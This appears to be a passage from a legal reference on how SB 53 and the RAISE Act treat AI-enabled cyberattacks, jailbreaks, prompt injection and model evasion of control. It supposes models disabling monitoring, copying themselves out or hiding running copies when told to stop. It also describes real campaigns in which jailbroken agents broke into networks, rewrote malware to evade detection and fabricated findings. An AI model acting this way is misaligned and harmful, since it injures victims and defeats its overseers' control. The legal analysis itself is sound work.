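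In the conduct item, "or" follows "no", so every form of oversight must be absent. The evasion item has no such negative, so evading either the developer or the user should be enough. Summaries tend to mention only one of the two. Goodwin refers to "evading developer control" and Cybersecurity Law Report to "evading user control". Covering both makes sense because who has control depends on the setting. During internal testing it is mostly the developer, but someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers may be the only person able to stop it.

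A jailbroken model follows its user's instructions and disregards the limits its developer set. The attorney general could argue that it has escaped the developer's control in a plain sense, and that the text doesn't require the escape to be unprompted. SB 53's findings mention "malicious uses", and California courts must construe the act liberally.

The subject of "evading" is the model. In a typical jailbreak, the user evades the developer's safeguards by tricking the model. Other parts of the laws separate what outsiders do to a model from what the model does. The list of critical safety incidents has separate entries for unauthorised access to a model's weights, "loss of control", and a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". Frameworks must also address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The drafters evidently had in mind a model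 that works against the people in charge of it.

California's findings also list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as separate examples. The definition's three items broadly correspond to these, with evasion matching loss of control, so it is less likely that the evasion item was meant to cover hacking by users.

Counting every jailbreak as evasion would also make the human oversight condition matter much less often. An attack directed by a criminal would fall outside the conduct item but would be covered by the evasion item whenever the criminal had bypassed a safeguard. The condition would still matter where there was no safeguard to bypass, as when the model did not recognise a request as harmful. But then a developer that trained its model to refuse hacking requests would face a catastrophic risk when a user got round the refusal, while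 a developer that imposed no such limits would have no control for the model to evade. The drafters are unlikely to have intended to reward the second developer.

For these reasons, a jailbreak alone is probably not evasion. But the item does not require the model to defy its user as well as its developer, or to act on its own initiative. Suppose a user tells a model to disable the developer's monitoring software and copy itself to an outside server, and the model does so. Although the user had the idea, the model itself defeated the developer's control, which fits the item's wording much better than answering a forbidden question does.

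The same approach covers a model that at first obeys a criminal and then goes beyond the criminal's orders. If the user tells it to stop and it hides a running copy of itself, it is evading its user's control, even though the user is a criminal. The case for coverage is weaker when a model misreads an instruction and attacks the wrong company, because misunderstanding the user is not obviously evading the user's control. A court would probably ask whether the user could still have redirected or stopped the model.

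Whether the definition covers hijacking by an outsider is less certain. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads, and the model follows them instead of its user's. Both the developer and the user may lose control, so the case for applying the evasion item is stronger than for a jailbreak. But the model is still following a person's instructions, and a developer could argue that the outsider took control and the model did not evade it. The attorney general's best reply is that the item protects only the control of the "developer or user", so a model that obeys a stranger against both of them evades their control.

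## What makes human oversight "meaningful", and whose oversight counts

If a jailbreak alone does not count as evasion, most hacking campaigns that people run with a frontier model can fall within the definition of catastrophic risk only through the conduct item. Whether they do then depends on the human oversight condition, but neither law specifies whose oversight counts, what that person must do, or at what stage of the attack.

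There are three main ways to read the condition. Under the broad reading, any person's real involvement takes an attack outside the conduct item, even if that person is the attacker. Under the decision-based reading, the involvement must shape the consequential decisions. Under the protective reading, only oversight meant to keep the model within lawful limits counts, so an attacker's direction does not.

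### What officials and lawyers have said

A search found no court decision, regulation or attorney general's opinion interpreting the phrase, and no published commentary setting out competing readings. The three readings and the arguments about them are this reference's own analysis, except where a source is named.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, gave the closest thing to an official view at a hearing on 10 August 2026, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently broken into other companies' systems, and Snow told legislators that there had been no attacker and that "No human directed the intrusions." He contrasted these cases with attacks ordered by a human adversary.

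Snow seems to have had the attacker's involvement in mind, which fits the broad and decision-based readings better than the protective one. But he was explaining how the incidents differed from ordinary threats, not interpreting the conduct item. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state had received any reports under SB 53, he said OpenAI had not met the threshold, and they then discussed casualties and damage. His office later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which does not settle the question either.

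The committees' briefing paper for that hearing, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the reporting duty only by the size of the harm and left out the human oversight condition. Law firms have mostly repeated the statutory words. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* shortens them to "no human oversight", omitting "meaningful", the hardest word to interpret. In a Cybersecurity Law Report article, Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine discussed the flexibility that "foreseeable" and "material" give companies, but none of the lawyers quoted there explained "meaningful".

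New York's Department of Financial Services could define "meaningful human oversight" for New York by making a rule. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes the department's guidance as dealing with registration and quarterly filing dates. A ruling in either state would probably influence the other without binding it. Until there is a rule or ruling, each developer applies its own reading when it decides which risks to assess.

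### Whose oversight it could be

At least four kinds of people may be involved when a model attacks a computer system. The operator is the person or group that sets the model to work on the attack. Staff at the developer may be watching how customers use the model. If the attack happens during a test, an outside evaluator may be running the model. The victim's security team may notice the intrusion and fight it.

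Read literally, the condition would count oversight by the victim. A hospital engineer who disconnects a server halfway through an attack may have intervened very meaningfully. But if this counted, an attack would fall outside the conduct item because the victim noticed it in time to limit the damage, which cannot be what the drafters wanted. Presumably the person must have some control over the model, not only over its target. Even a reader who relies on the plain words therefore has to add a limit that is not in the text, which makes it harder to reject the protective reading merely because it adds one too.

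Of the other three, the operator matters most. The evasion item refers to the "frontier developer or user", while the conduct item uses only the word "human". If the drafters had wanted to count the developer's oversight and not the user's, they could have named the developer there too.

A developer's staff could also provide human oversight, but much of developers' monitoring is automatic. At the August hearing, John Lindsay of OpenAI described real-time checks on risky requests, and Kyla Guru of Anthropic described systems that look for patterns of misuse after the fact. Automatic blocking is not human oversight, and an analyst who reviews a case a week later did not oversee the attack while it was happening.

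The result would be even stranger if an analyst who saw a live attack and left the account open counted as overseeing it. The attack would then fall outside the conduct item because the company had noticed it and done nothing. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the analyst exercised control over what the model did. The same test would work for an evaluator, who is in effect the model's user during an evaluation, and it matters a great deal when developers monitor their own agents.

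### What the person does, and when

An operator can be involved in an attack by choosing the goal, approving steps, watching, or reading the logs afterwards. Not all of these fit the words "oversight, intervention, or supervision".

Of the forms of human involvement, choosing the goal fits the words "oversight" and "supervision" least well. Lindsay told the committee that a capable system, "once given an objective", can automate an attack from end to end. The person who supplies the objective has caused the attack, but the two words usually describe what someone does while an activity is under way. Parents who send a child to the shop, for example, have not supervised the trip. SB 1047 described unrequested conduct with the phrase "other than at the request of a user", which neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act uses. So an instruction to start an attack is probably not enough by itself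 to count as meaningful human oversight.

Approvals fit better because each one is a decision point, where a person approves, redirects or stops what the model does next. How meaningful an approval is depends on what the person knows and what would happen if they refused. An operator who approves a proposal to wipe a company's backups makes a real decision if they understand the proposal and could prevent it by refusing, but much less of one if they see only the question "Continue?"

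Someone who follows an attack as it happens and could stop it is supervising it in the ordinary sense, even without typing any commands. A person watching text scroll past can't keep up with a model that issues several commands a second, and so isn't supervising it. Neither is a person who can see everything but has no way to stop the attack.

Reading the logs later cannot affect what the model has already done. In an attack that lasts several days, however, an operator who reads Monday's log on Tuesday morning before letting the model continue is overseeing Tuesday's work, though not Monday's.

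Whether the conduct item applies can depend on the period over which a court judges human involvement. If the court looks at the whole campaign, one careful decision on the first day could take everything that followed outside the item. If it looks only at the step that did the damage, the item could apply even though people had shaped almost everything. For example, they might spend weeks choosing the victim, studying its network and planning the attack, and then let the model encrypt every computer in three minutes by itself.

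The text gives some support to each approach. The condition describes "conduct" that is a cyberattack, which suggests looking at the attack as a whole. But the harm must also arise from an incident in which the model engaged in such conduct, so human involvement unrelated to the harmful part should not matter much. The most sensible compromise is to ask whether a person had real influence over the steps that led to the harm, no matter when they exercised it. Approving the encryption in advance would then count if the operator knew roughly what it would do, but a decision about an unrelated server would not.

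The words "single incident" create a difficulty for both the attorney general and the developer. Suppose a gang uses a model to attack forty companies. A gang member closely directs the first three attacks, and the model carries out the other thirty-seven alone. The attorney general may need to treat all forty as one incident to reach $1 billion in damage, but that makes it easier for the developer to cite the gang member's work on the first three as evidence of human oversight. The developer would like to treat the attacks as separate when adding up the damage but as one incident when looking for human involvement.

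### The case for each reading

The broad reading has the simplest textual argument. The condition uses "human" without qualification and does not mention good motives or the number of decisions a person must make. The change from "limited" to "no meaningful" in September 2025 also supports this reading. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the definition of an "artificial intelligence model" refers to a model's "level of autonomy", but the conduct item depends on whether a human was involved, not on how autonomous the model was.

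The state can also prosecute a human attacker, whereas if no human is in charge it can pursue only the developer, which is a practical reason to treat the two kinds of attack differently. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan observed that a person who carries out a cyberattack commits a crime and is liable for it, but that a frontier model could now carry one out without a human actor. She was asking who should bear the liability, not defending the condition, but the contrast she drew supports it.

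The broad reading leaves little for the conduct item to cover. Almost every criminal who uses a model will check on it at some point, at least to collect the money. The conduct item would then cover few cyberattacks except those that nobody wanted, and many of these would already fall under the evasion item. Almost nothing in the conduct item's treatment of cyberattacks would correspond to SB 53's finding about malicious uses. The size of the danger would also be irrelevant, since a model that lets one amateur do the work of fifty experts would fall outside the conduct item as long as the amateur paid attention.

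The word "meaningful" matters more under the decision-based reading, where the test is whether a person or the model made the choices that determined what happened, such as which systems to enter, what to destroy and when to stop. This reading fits the condition's most plausible purpose, given the trade groups' complaint about existing software. Such software does not make those choices for an attacker, and a model that does has replaced skilled people.

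But the statutes list supervision separately from intervention, and a person can supervise without deciding anything. A driving instructor who sits silently beside a competent learner for an hour has still supervised the drive. If silent watching never counts, the decision-based reading leaves the word "supervision" with almost no effect. The best reply is that a watcher who understands what is happening and could stop it is continually deciding to let it continue. That reply gives the word an effect but makes the test harder to apply, because nobody else can easily tell whether the watcher was paying attention.

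The decision-based reading also depends on facts that a developer may not have. The developer's records may show that a customer typed "yes", but not whether the customer had read the proposal or discussed it for an hour with colleagues in another chat program. Under New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, a developer would often have to guess at these facts.

The protective reading takes "oversight" to mean a safeguard against harm. Regulators, engineers and managers usually mean this when they speak of human oversight of AI, and SB 53 uses the word in this sense when it requires large developers to address the risk of a model circumventing "oversight mechanisms". If the word means the same thing in the conduct item, a ransomware gang directing a model provides no oversight, because its direction is what makes the model dangerous. The finding about malicious uses supports this reading, as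 does the instruction to California courts to construe the act liberally.

On the protective reading, however, the condition would exclude hardly any cyberattacks, because nearly everyone who launches one intends to break the law. The main exception would be something like an authorised security test in which a responsible person kept the model to the agreed targets but it still caused a disaster. The drafters extended the condition to cyberattacks in September 2025, and a court would be reluctant to conclude that this changed almost nothing. The evasion item also counts against this reading, because it protects the control of the "user" whether or not the user is law-abiding. The drafters apparently considered a user's control to be real whatever the user's aims.

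It can also be unclear whether an attacker's direction of a model is lawful. An officer in a foreign intelligence service may supervise a model closely to make sure it follows orders that are legal in that country, so the protective reading would need a rule about whose law applies. The definition already settles this for attacks by the US government, because it excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

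The decision-based reading seems the best fit of the three, provided that someone who watches the attack, understands it and could stop it also counts as overseeing it. This reading gives some effect to every word in the condition and still covers attacks that a criminal does little more than start. A developer could reasonably argue for the broad reading, especially given the drafting history. The protective reading describes what many people would want the laws to cover, but it is the hardest to reconcile with the text.

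A developer can also assess more than the law requires. Anthropic's announcement of its SB 53 compliance framework lists "cyber offense" among the threats the framework covers, without limiting the phrase to attacks that lack human oversight. This reflects one company's choice and is only weak evidence of what the definition requires.

### Similar words in other laws

Lawmakers have had to decide how much human involvement is enough in other settings, mainly in data protection. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", such as an automatic refusal of credit. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by having an employee sign off whatever the software recommends. The guidelines require oversight to be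 more than a "token gesture", carried out by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers the relevant data.

European courts have also considered whether the people who formally approve decisions actually make them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in decisions to cut off drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The lender's employee may make the final choice, but the score largely determines it. By analogy, an operator who always accepts a model's recommendations is not really making the decisions.

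The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 comes closest to the American wording. It treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The act does not define "meaningful" either, but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics. It also lets ministers specify by regulation cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. New York's regulator could use its own rulemaking power in the same way.

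California has a more detailed test in its privacy rules on automated decision-making technology, which the state approved six days before Newsom signed SB 53. Under these rules, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the technology's output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. SB 53 does not refer to the rules, which govern businesses that use software for significant decisions about consumers, such as hiring or lending. A court might still find them useful as an example of how the state uses similar words.

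California's *Senate Bill No. 833* (2025), from the same legislative session, began as a statement of intent to stop AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure without human oversight. According to a later California Assembly committee analysis, a human at a state agency would have to monitor the system and, with some exceptions, approve any plan or action it proposed. This is far more demanding than anything in SB 53, and it shows that legislators were able to specify what human oversight requires.

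The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, is closer to the subject of cyberattacks because it deals with deliberate harm. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department deliberately left "appropriate" flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input, even if an operator is watching and can override it. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, such supervision might be enough to take an attack outside the conduct item. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities.

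| Law or rule | What it judges | Whose involvement it judges | Effect of enough involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision about a person | Staff of the organisation that decides | The article's restrictions do not apply |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision about a person | Not specified, but usually the organisation's staff | The special rules on automated decisions do not apply |
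| California privacy rules | A significant decision about a consumer | The business's human decision-maker | The rules on automated decisions do not apply |
| California SB 833 | An AI system's plans and actions on critical infrastructure | Oversight personnel at state agencies | The agency does what the bill requires |
| Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | The design and use of a weapon | Commanders and operators | The weapon meets the policy |
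| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, conduct item | A cyberattack or serious crime | Not specified | The attack falls outside the conduct item |

These tests work because the human is there to protect someone. A bank employee who reviews an automatic refusal of credit may spot a mistake and correct it, so it makes sense to relax the rules when the employee has real power to make corrections. In a cyberattack, the operator's skill and attention usually make things worse for the victim. An expert hacker who understands everything the model reports and can change its plans at any time would easily pass California's privacy test, apart from the question of whether a criminal can have "authority". A careless beginner would fail it. If a court borrowed the test unchanged, the conduct item would cover the beginner's attack but not the expert's.

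A lender that relies on human involvement controls its own staff, so it can train them and keep records to show a regulator. In a cyberattack, the developer benefits legally from human involvement, but the operator is a stranger to the developer and has good reason to hide their involvement. An attack also consists of many small choices spread over hours or weeks, so there is usually no single decision to examine.

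The data protection tests are still partly useful here. Under all of them, approval as a mere formality is not enough. They also provide sensible questions to ask about an operator, such as whether the person understood what the model proposed and had the power to change it. The answers help show who controlled an attack, but not whether that control made it less dangerous.

### A ten-hour attack under each reading

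Suppose an operator tells a frontier model to break into a particular logistics company and shut it down. Over ten hours, the model takes 1,000 actions, such as scanning for weaknesses, stealing passwords and encrypting files. It pauses five times to ask for permission, and each time the operator looks at its message for about a minute and approves. The losses exceed $1 billion, and the model never escapes anyone's control.

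The operator spends five of the 600 minutes on approvals, less than 1% of the time. If the approvals are evenly spaced, each one follows about 200 actions, and a minute allows 0.3 seconds per action. The operator cannot have checked the actions individually, but a minute is long enough to read a short summary and make a choice.

Under the broad reading, the conduct item does not apply, because the operator chose the victim and returned five times to authorise more work. On any ordinary view that is real involvement, even though it took a small share of the time.

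Under the decision-based reading, the result depends on the content of the five messages. Suppose they requested approval to use a stolen administrator password, move into the backup system, copy the customer database, encrypt the files and delete the recovery copies. If the operator understood each request and the model would have obeyed a refusal, a person made the main choices, and the conduct item probably does not apply. If each message only reported that the work was going well and requested approval to continue, the model made those choices, and the conduct item probably does apply.

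The timing of the approvals could also matter. If the fifth came in the eighth hour and covered only the customer database, the operator had no say over the encryption that caused most of the loss. A court that looked at the steps leading to the harm could find that those steps lacked meaningful human oversight, even though the operator had made four or five real decisions earlier in the day.

Under the protective reading, the conduct item applies regardless of what was in the messages, because the operator was trying to make the attack succeed and nobody was trying to keep the model within the law.

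Suppose the operator gives the same first instruction and goes to bed, and the model does everything else without asking. In its full form, the broad reading still takes the attack outside the conduct item, because choosing the victim is real involvement. But the reading is weakest here, since the operator did nothing resembling oversight, intervention or supervision once the attack had begun. A developer would have to persuade a court that giving an order is a way of overseeing how someone carries it out.

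The conduct item probably applies under the decision-based reading. The choice of victim was consequential, but the model decided how to get in, what to damage and when to stop, and the operator had no chance to react to any of it. The developer's argument would be stronger if the first instruction had been a detailed plan that named the systems to encrypt and their order. The protective reading gives the same result as before.

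| Reading | Five approvals | No approvals after the first instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Conduct item does not apply | Does not apply, but the argument is weak |
| Decision-based | Depends on what the operator understood and decided | Probably applies, unless the instruction was a detailed plan |
| Protective | Conduct item applies | Conduct item applies |

If the operator had stayed up and watched all ten hours without typing anything, the broad reading would exclude the attack and the protective reading would include it. The decision-based reading would depend on whether the operator could follow what the model was doing, at an average of one action every 36 seconds, and could have stopped it. The developer's logs would probably show the 1,000 actions and no sign of the operator.

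## Hacking campaigns directed by people

In most documented hacking campaigns that people ran with AI models, a person chose the victims and made at least some of the important later decisions, so these attacks probably fall outside the conduct item. A few campaigns from autumn 2026 come closer to meeting it, because the operator seems to have done little after giving the first instructions. On the published figures, none of these campaigns came near 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, so whether a real human-directed campaign counts towards catastrophic risk has not yet depended on the human oversight condition. The condition matters more when a large developer has to assess what such a campaign could do in future.

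Nearly everything known about these campaigns comes from AI developers and security companies, and each sees only part of an operation. A developer sees the requests that reach its own model. A security company may find the attackers' tools and stolen files on a badly protected server.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an espionage operation that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its account that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

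The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had built an attack framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The framework split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed them to separate instances of the model. The operators also told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests. This jailbreak probably does not count as the model evading its developer's control.

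Anthropic said the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and estimated that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. In a shorter post about the campaign, Anthropic described the people's role as "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". "Campaign" here seems to mean the operation against one target, because the full report describes operators starting each campaign by entering a target. Intrusions that failed early presumably involved fewer decisions.

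People did most of the early work, picking the targets, setting up the framework and persuading the model to take part. The model then mapped the networks of several targets at once without human guidance.

The model found a weakness, wrote and tested code to exploit it, and wrote up its findings. The framework then paused until a person had reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. In Anthropic's example of this sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

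After the break-in, the model collected passwords and other credentials and tested them to find out which of the victim's systems each one opened. People reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. The model then searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value, and a person approved the final choice of data to take.

In Anthropic's example of a database theft, the model worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. That approval came last, after the model had created a hidden account for later use and downloaded the results to a local system. The model then documented the whole operation, and the evidence suggests that the group passed its continuing access to other teams.

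If the shorter reviews were for the shorter runs, human review took about 3% to 5% of the working time in these two examples. That is well below Anthropic's estimate that people did 10% to 20% of the work, which may also include choosing targets and preparing the framework.

The model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The checking also matters for the human oversight condition, because an operator who has to verify a stolen password before using it is likely to understand what they are approving. Operators would have less reason to pay attention if the model were more reliable.

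GTG-1002 closely resembles the version of the ten-hour attack in which the model asks for specific permissions. People decided whether to break in, whether to use stolen credentials on sensitive systems and what to take. Those are the consequential decisions in an espionage operation, so the campaign probably falls outside the conduct item under the decision-based reading. It certainly falls outside under the broad reading. It would fall within the item under the protective reading, because none of the people involved was trying to keep the model within the law.

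Anthropic's descriptions would help both sides in a dispute. One heading in the full report refers to "autonomous operations with human supervision", and the statutes also use the word "supervision". But the post describes a cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Anthropic was describing who did the work, not making a legal judgement, and SB 53 had not yet taken effect.

### The dispute over the autonomy figure

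Security researchers quickly questioned Anthropic's account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some called it "made up" and others thought the company had overstated the incident. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) focused on the autonomy figure. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. The Stack quoted a consultant who complained that Anthropic had not published any indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own networks. Live Science described opinion as split in *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber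 attack*.

Some critics noted that only a few of about 30 attempts worked. That is a fair point about the model's skill, but it has little to do with who was in charge, since a model can also fail when it acts without human help.

The better objection is that Anthropic inferred the model's share of the work from the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. Software must have sent the requests that arrived several times a second, but a person could still have been watching. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. If operators checked passwords in another program or read stolen files themselves, the count would miss that work and overstate the model's share.

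The full report says the model did 80% to 90% of the "tactical work", while the post says it did 80% to 90% of "the campaign", which is a bigger claim. The day after publishing the post, Anthropic corrected its statement about the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Several kinds of evidence could settle the matter. Time-stamped session logs that separate what a person typed from what the framework generated would show how many approvals people gave and what each one covered. The framework's code would show whether it waited for an answer or continued by default. Logs from the victims would confirm when the intrusions happened. The operators' chats with each other would show how much they discussed each step, but probably only an intelligence agency or the seizure of a server could produce them. Anthropic presumably has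 the session logs, but perhaps not the rest.

How much of the work people did matters less for the statutes than for the debate about what AI models can do. If the critics are right that people did more of it, GTG-1002 is even further outside the conduct item, but people made the main choices even on Anthropic's account. The result under the decision-based reading would change only if the approvals were a formality, for example because operators accepted every proposal within seconds.

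### The August 2025 extortion campaign

A few months earlier, a single criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and demand money not to release it. Anthropic (2025) tracked the case as GTG-2002 and described it as "vibe hacking", in which a coding agent carries out an operation on the victims' networks. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the campaign hit at least 17 organisations in government, health care, emergency services and religion within about a month, with demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

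The model helped at nearly every stage. It analysed stolen financial records to set the size of the extortion demands and wrote the ransom notes, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude*. Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's summary of the interview. Yet Anthropic's November report contrasted the case with GTG-1002 because people were still closely involved in the extortion campaign and directing its operations.

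Both descriptions can be accurate, because the model carried out each stage and a person directed it. "End-to-end" describes how much of the work the model did, while the human oversight condition depends on what the person contributed. Since a person directed the campaign, it falls outside the conduct item under the broad reading and probably under the decision-based reading too.

The ransom amounts complicate this a little, because a gang's leader would normally decide how much to ask for, and here the model worked it out. A court using the decision-based reading would want to know whether the extortionist reviewed the amounts before sending the notes. The extortionist did choose to extort money and to do it this way. In GTG-1002, which Anthropic considered the more autonomous of the two operations, people kept the final say over its goals.

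The 17 ransom demands could have totaled at most $8.5 million, if each was for $500,000. Ransom demands are a poor measure of damage, since recovering from an intrusion can cost more than the ransom. But losses would have had to be more than 100 times that total to reach the $1 billion threshold, and a court might not treat 17 separate thefts as one incident.

### Campaigns disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. SB 53 was in force for nearly all of that period. The cases range from people who used Claude as an engineering assistant to groups whose agents worked against several victims at once for hours or days.

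One of them, GTG-20006, is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to the group known as Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A person made each targeting decision and directed the model as it ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved through their networks.

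Other parts of the same operation ran unattended. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until it passed undetected. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage. The human operator mainly stepped in to adjust the written instructions that drove these workflows. By choosing the victim and setting up the job to take its files, the operator influenced the harm, even if they were not watching when the files were copied. A court that looked only at the copying might find no human involvement.

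The operators in GTG-50014, the label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, directed the model more loosely. ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. The operators gave the model a general goal, such as using a particular credential or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. The model examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran scripts, and continued until it had finished. Anthropic found that the operators very often did not understand the systems they were stealing from and left the specifics to the model.

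One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also extracted more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. People were more visible at the end, when they posted stolen material on a public website to pressure a victim into paying.

This case is harder for a developer than GTG-1002. An operator who does not understand a network cannot make an informed choice about what to do inside it, and uninformed approval counts for little under the decision-based reading. The operator still chose the provider and decided what to do with the data. But for many victims the harm was the theft itself, and the model seems to have decided how to carry it out.

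People may also do the risky work themselves and automate the rest. GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted about fifty organisations. Thirteen agents collected material, much of it public, on a schedule and with no human involved. The operators took a direct part in intrusions and focused that effort on victims in China.

#### The autumn disclosures

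In November 2026 Google reported an operation with even less human involvement at the point of attack. Its security analysts found an exposed server holding a framework called exploit_agent, connected to several language models. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after an update to find the flaw that the update fixed, then drafts an attack on unpatched systems and launches it. Comments on the server were in Russian, and the victim data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

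The headline of Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, goes further than the evidence. Otto quotes Google's narrower claim that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), gave a similarly limited account in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, listing finding the flaw, writing the attack code and using it to gain access.

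The server also held stolen data and scripts for exploring a network after a break-in, but Google did not establish that the data came from the framework's attacks. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* noted this and the lack of a victim count. A configuration comment described the project as a "pilot".

Three days earlier the FBI had warned about ARTEX, a free tool that lets several AI agents test a network for weaknesses. Its developer said it was for authorised testing. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the tool turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands and needs minimal human interaction after that. Attackers had used it since at least August. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim, and one campaign against South Korean financial institutions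 took personal information about some 67,000 people. The FBI described what the tool allows, which does not prove that every operator let it run unsupervised.

The best evidence that an operator left the work to the agents comes from Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge. He described a Chinese-speaking hacker who began attacking online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September 2026. Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites with just a few instructions* reports that each of the hacker's instructions contained fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents tried to breach more than 1,200 websites and changed their approach as they went. They worked for an average of about 23 hours in the attacks that succeeded.

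Fagerland estimated the total cost at about $5,000, or $50 for each successful breach, which implies around 100 successes. He said he had previously thought such attacks would need some human oversight. A fairly precise instruction can fit in a hundred Chinese characters, so the length of the messages does not prove that the operator left every decision to the agents. The instructions would be the best evidence, if NorForge or a court published them.

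A highly automated attack can still depend on a person throughout, as some recent operations did. In BOSSAI, which the security company Acronis disclosed on 4 November, one operator used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that the agents did not communicate with one another and that the operator coordinated their work.

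#### Cases that the laws may not reach anyway

Some of these attacks may fall outside the definition whatever the operator did, because the definition covers only frontier models. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, partly for their low cost. In BOSSAI, commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused to carry out attacks, so the operator turned to weaker models running on rented hardware. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply to these models if they were trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. The 1,200-website campaign combined DeepSeek with Claude Code, so a regulator would have to work out which model did what.

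In many cases of misuse, the model helps a person but does not carry out the attack. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Where the model did nothing more than that, it probably only assisted, so the question of oversight would not arise.

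An attacker's plan may also differ from what happened. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, Symantec researchers used a decoy server in summer 2026 to capture the instructions for an agent that could take up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval. The server did not run the attacker's tools, so the instructions do not establish that an attack on that scale took place without human involvement. They do show what somebody intended, and a developer could reasonably treat them as evidence of a foreseeable risk.

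### Who acted at each stage

In the table below, "human" means people made the decisions and did most of the work. "Model" means the model did the work and the sources report no human decision during that stage. "Both" means the model did much of the work while a person directed or approved it. "Probably" marks an inference from the sources.

| Campaign | Choosing the target | Reconnaissance | Intrusion | Moving through the network | Taking data | Extortion or use |
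|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 (extortion, 2025) | Probably human | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| GTG-1002 (espionage, 2025) | Human | Model | Both | Both | Both | Probably human |
| GTG-20006 (espionage, 2026) | Human | Both | Both | Both | Both, with some scheduled jobs run by the model alone | Not stated |
| GTG-50014 (ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026) | Both | Model | Both | Probably model | Model | Human |
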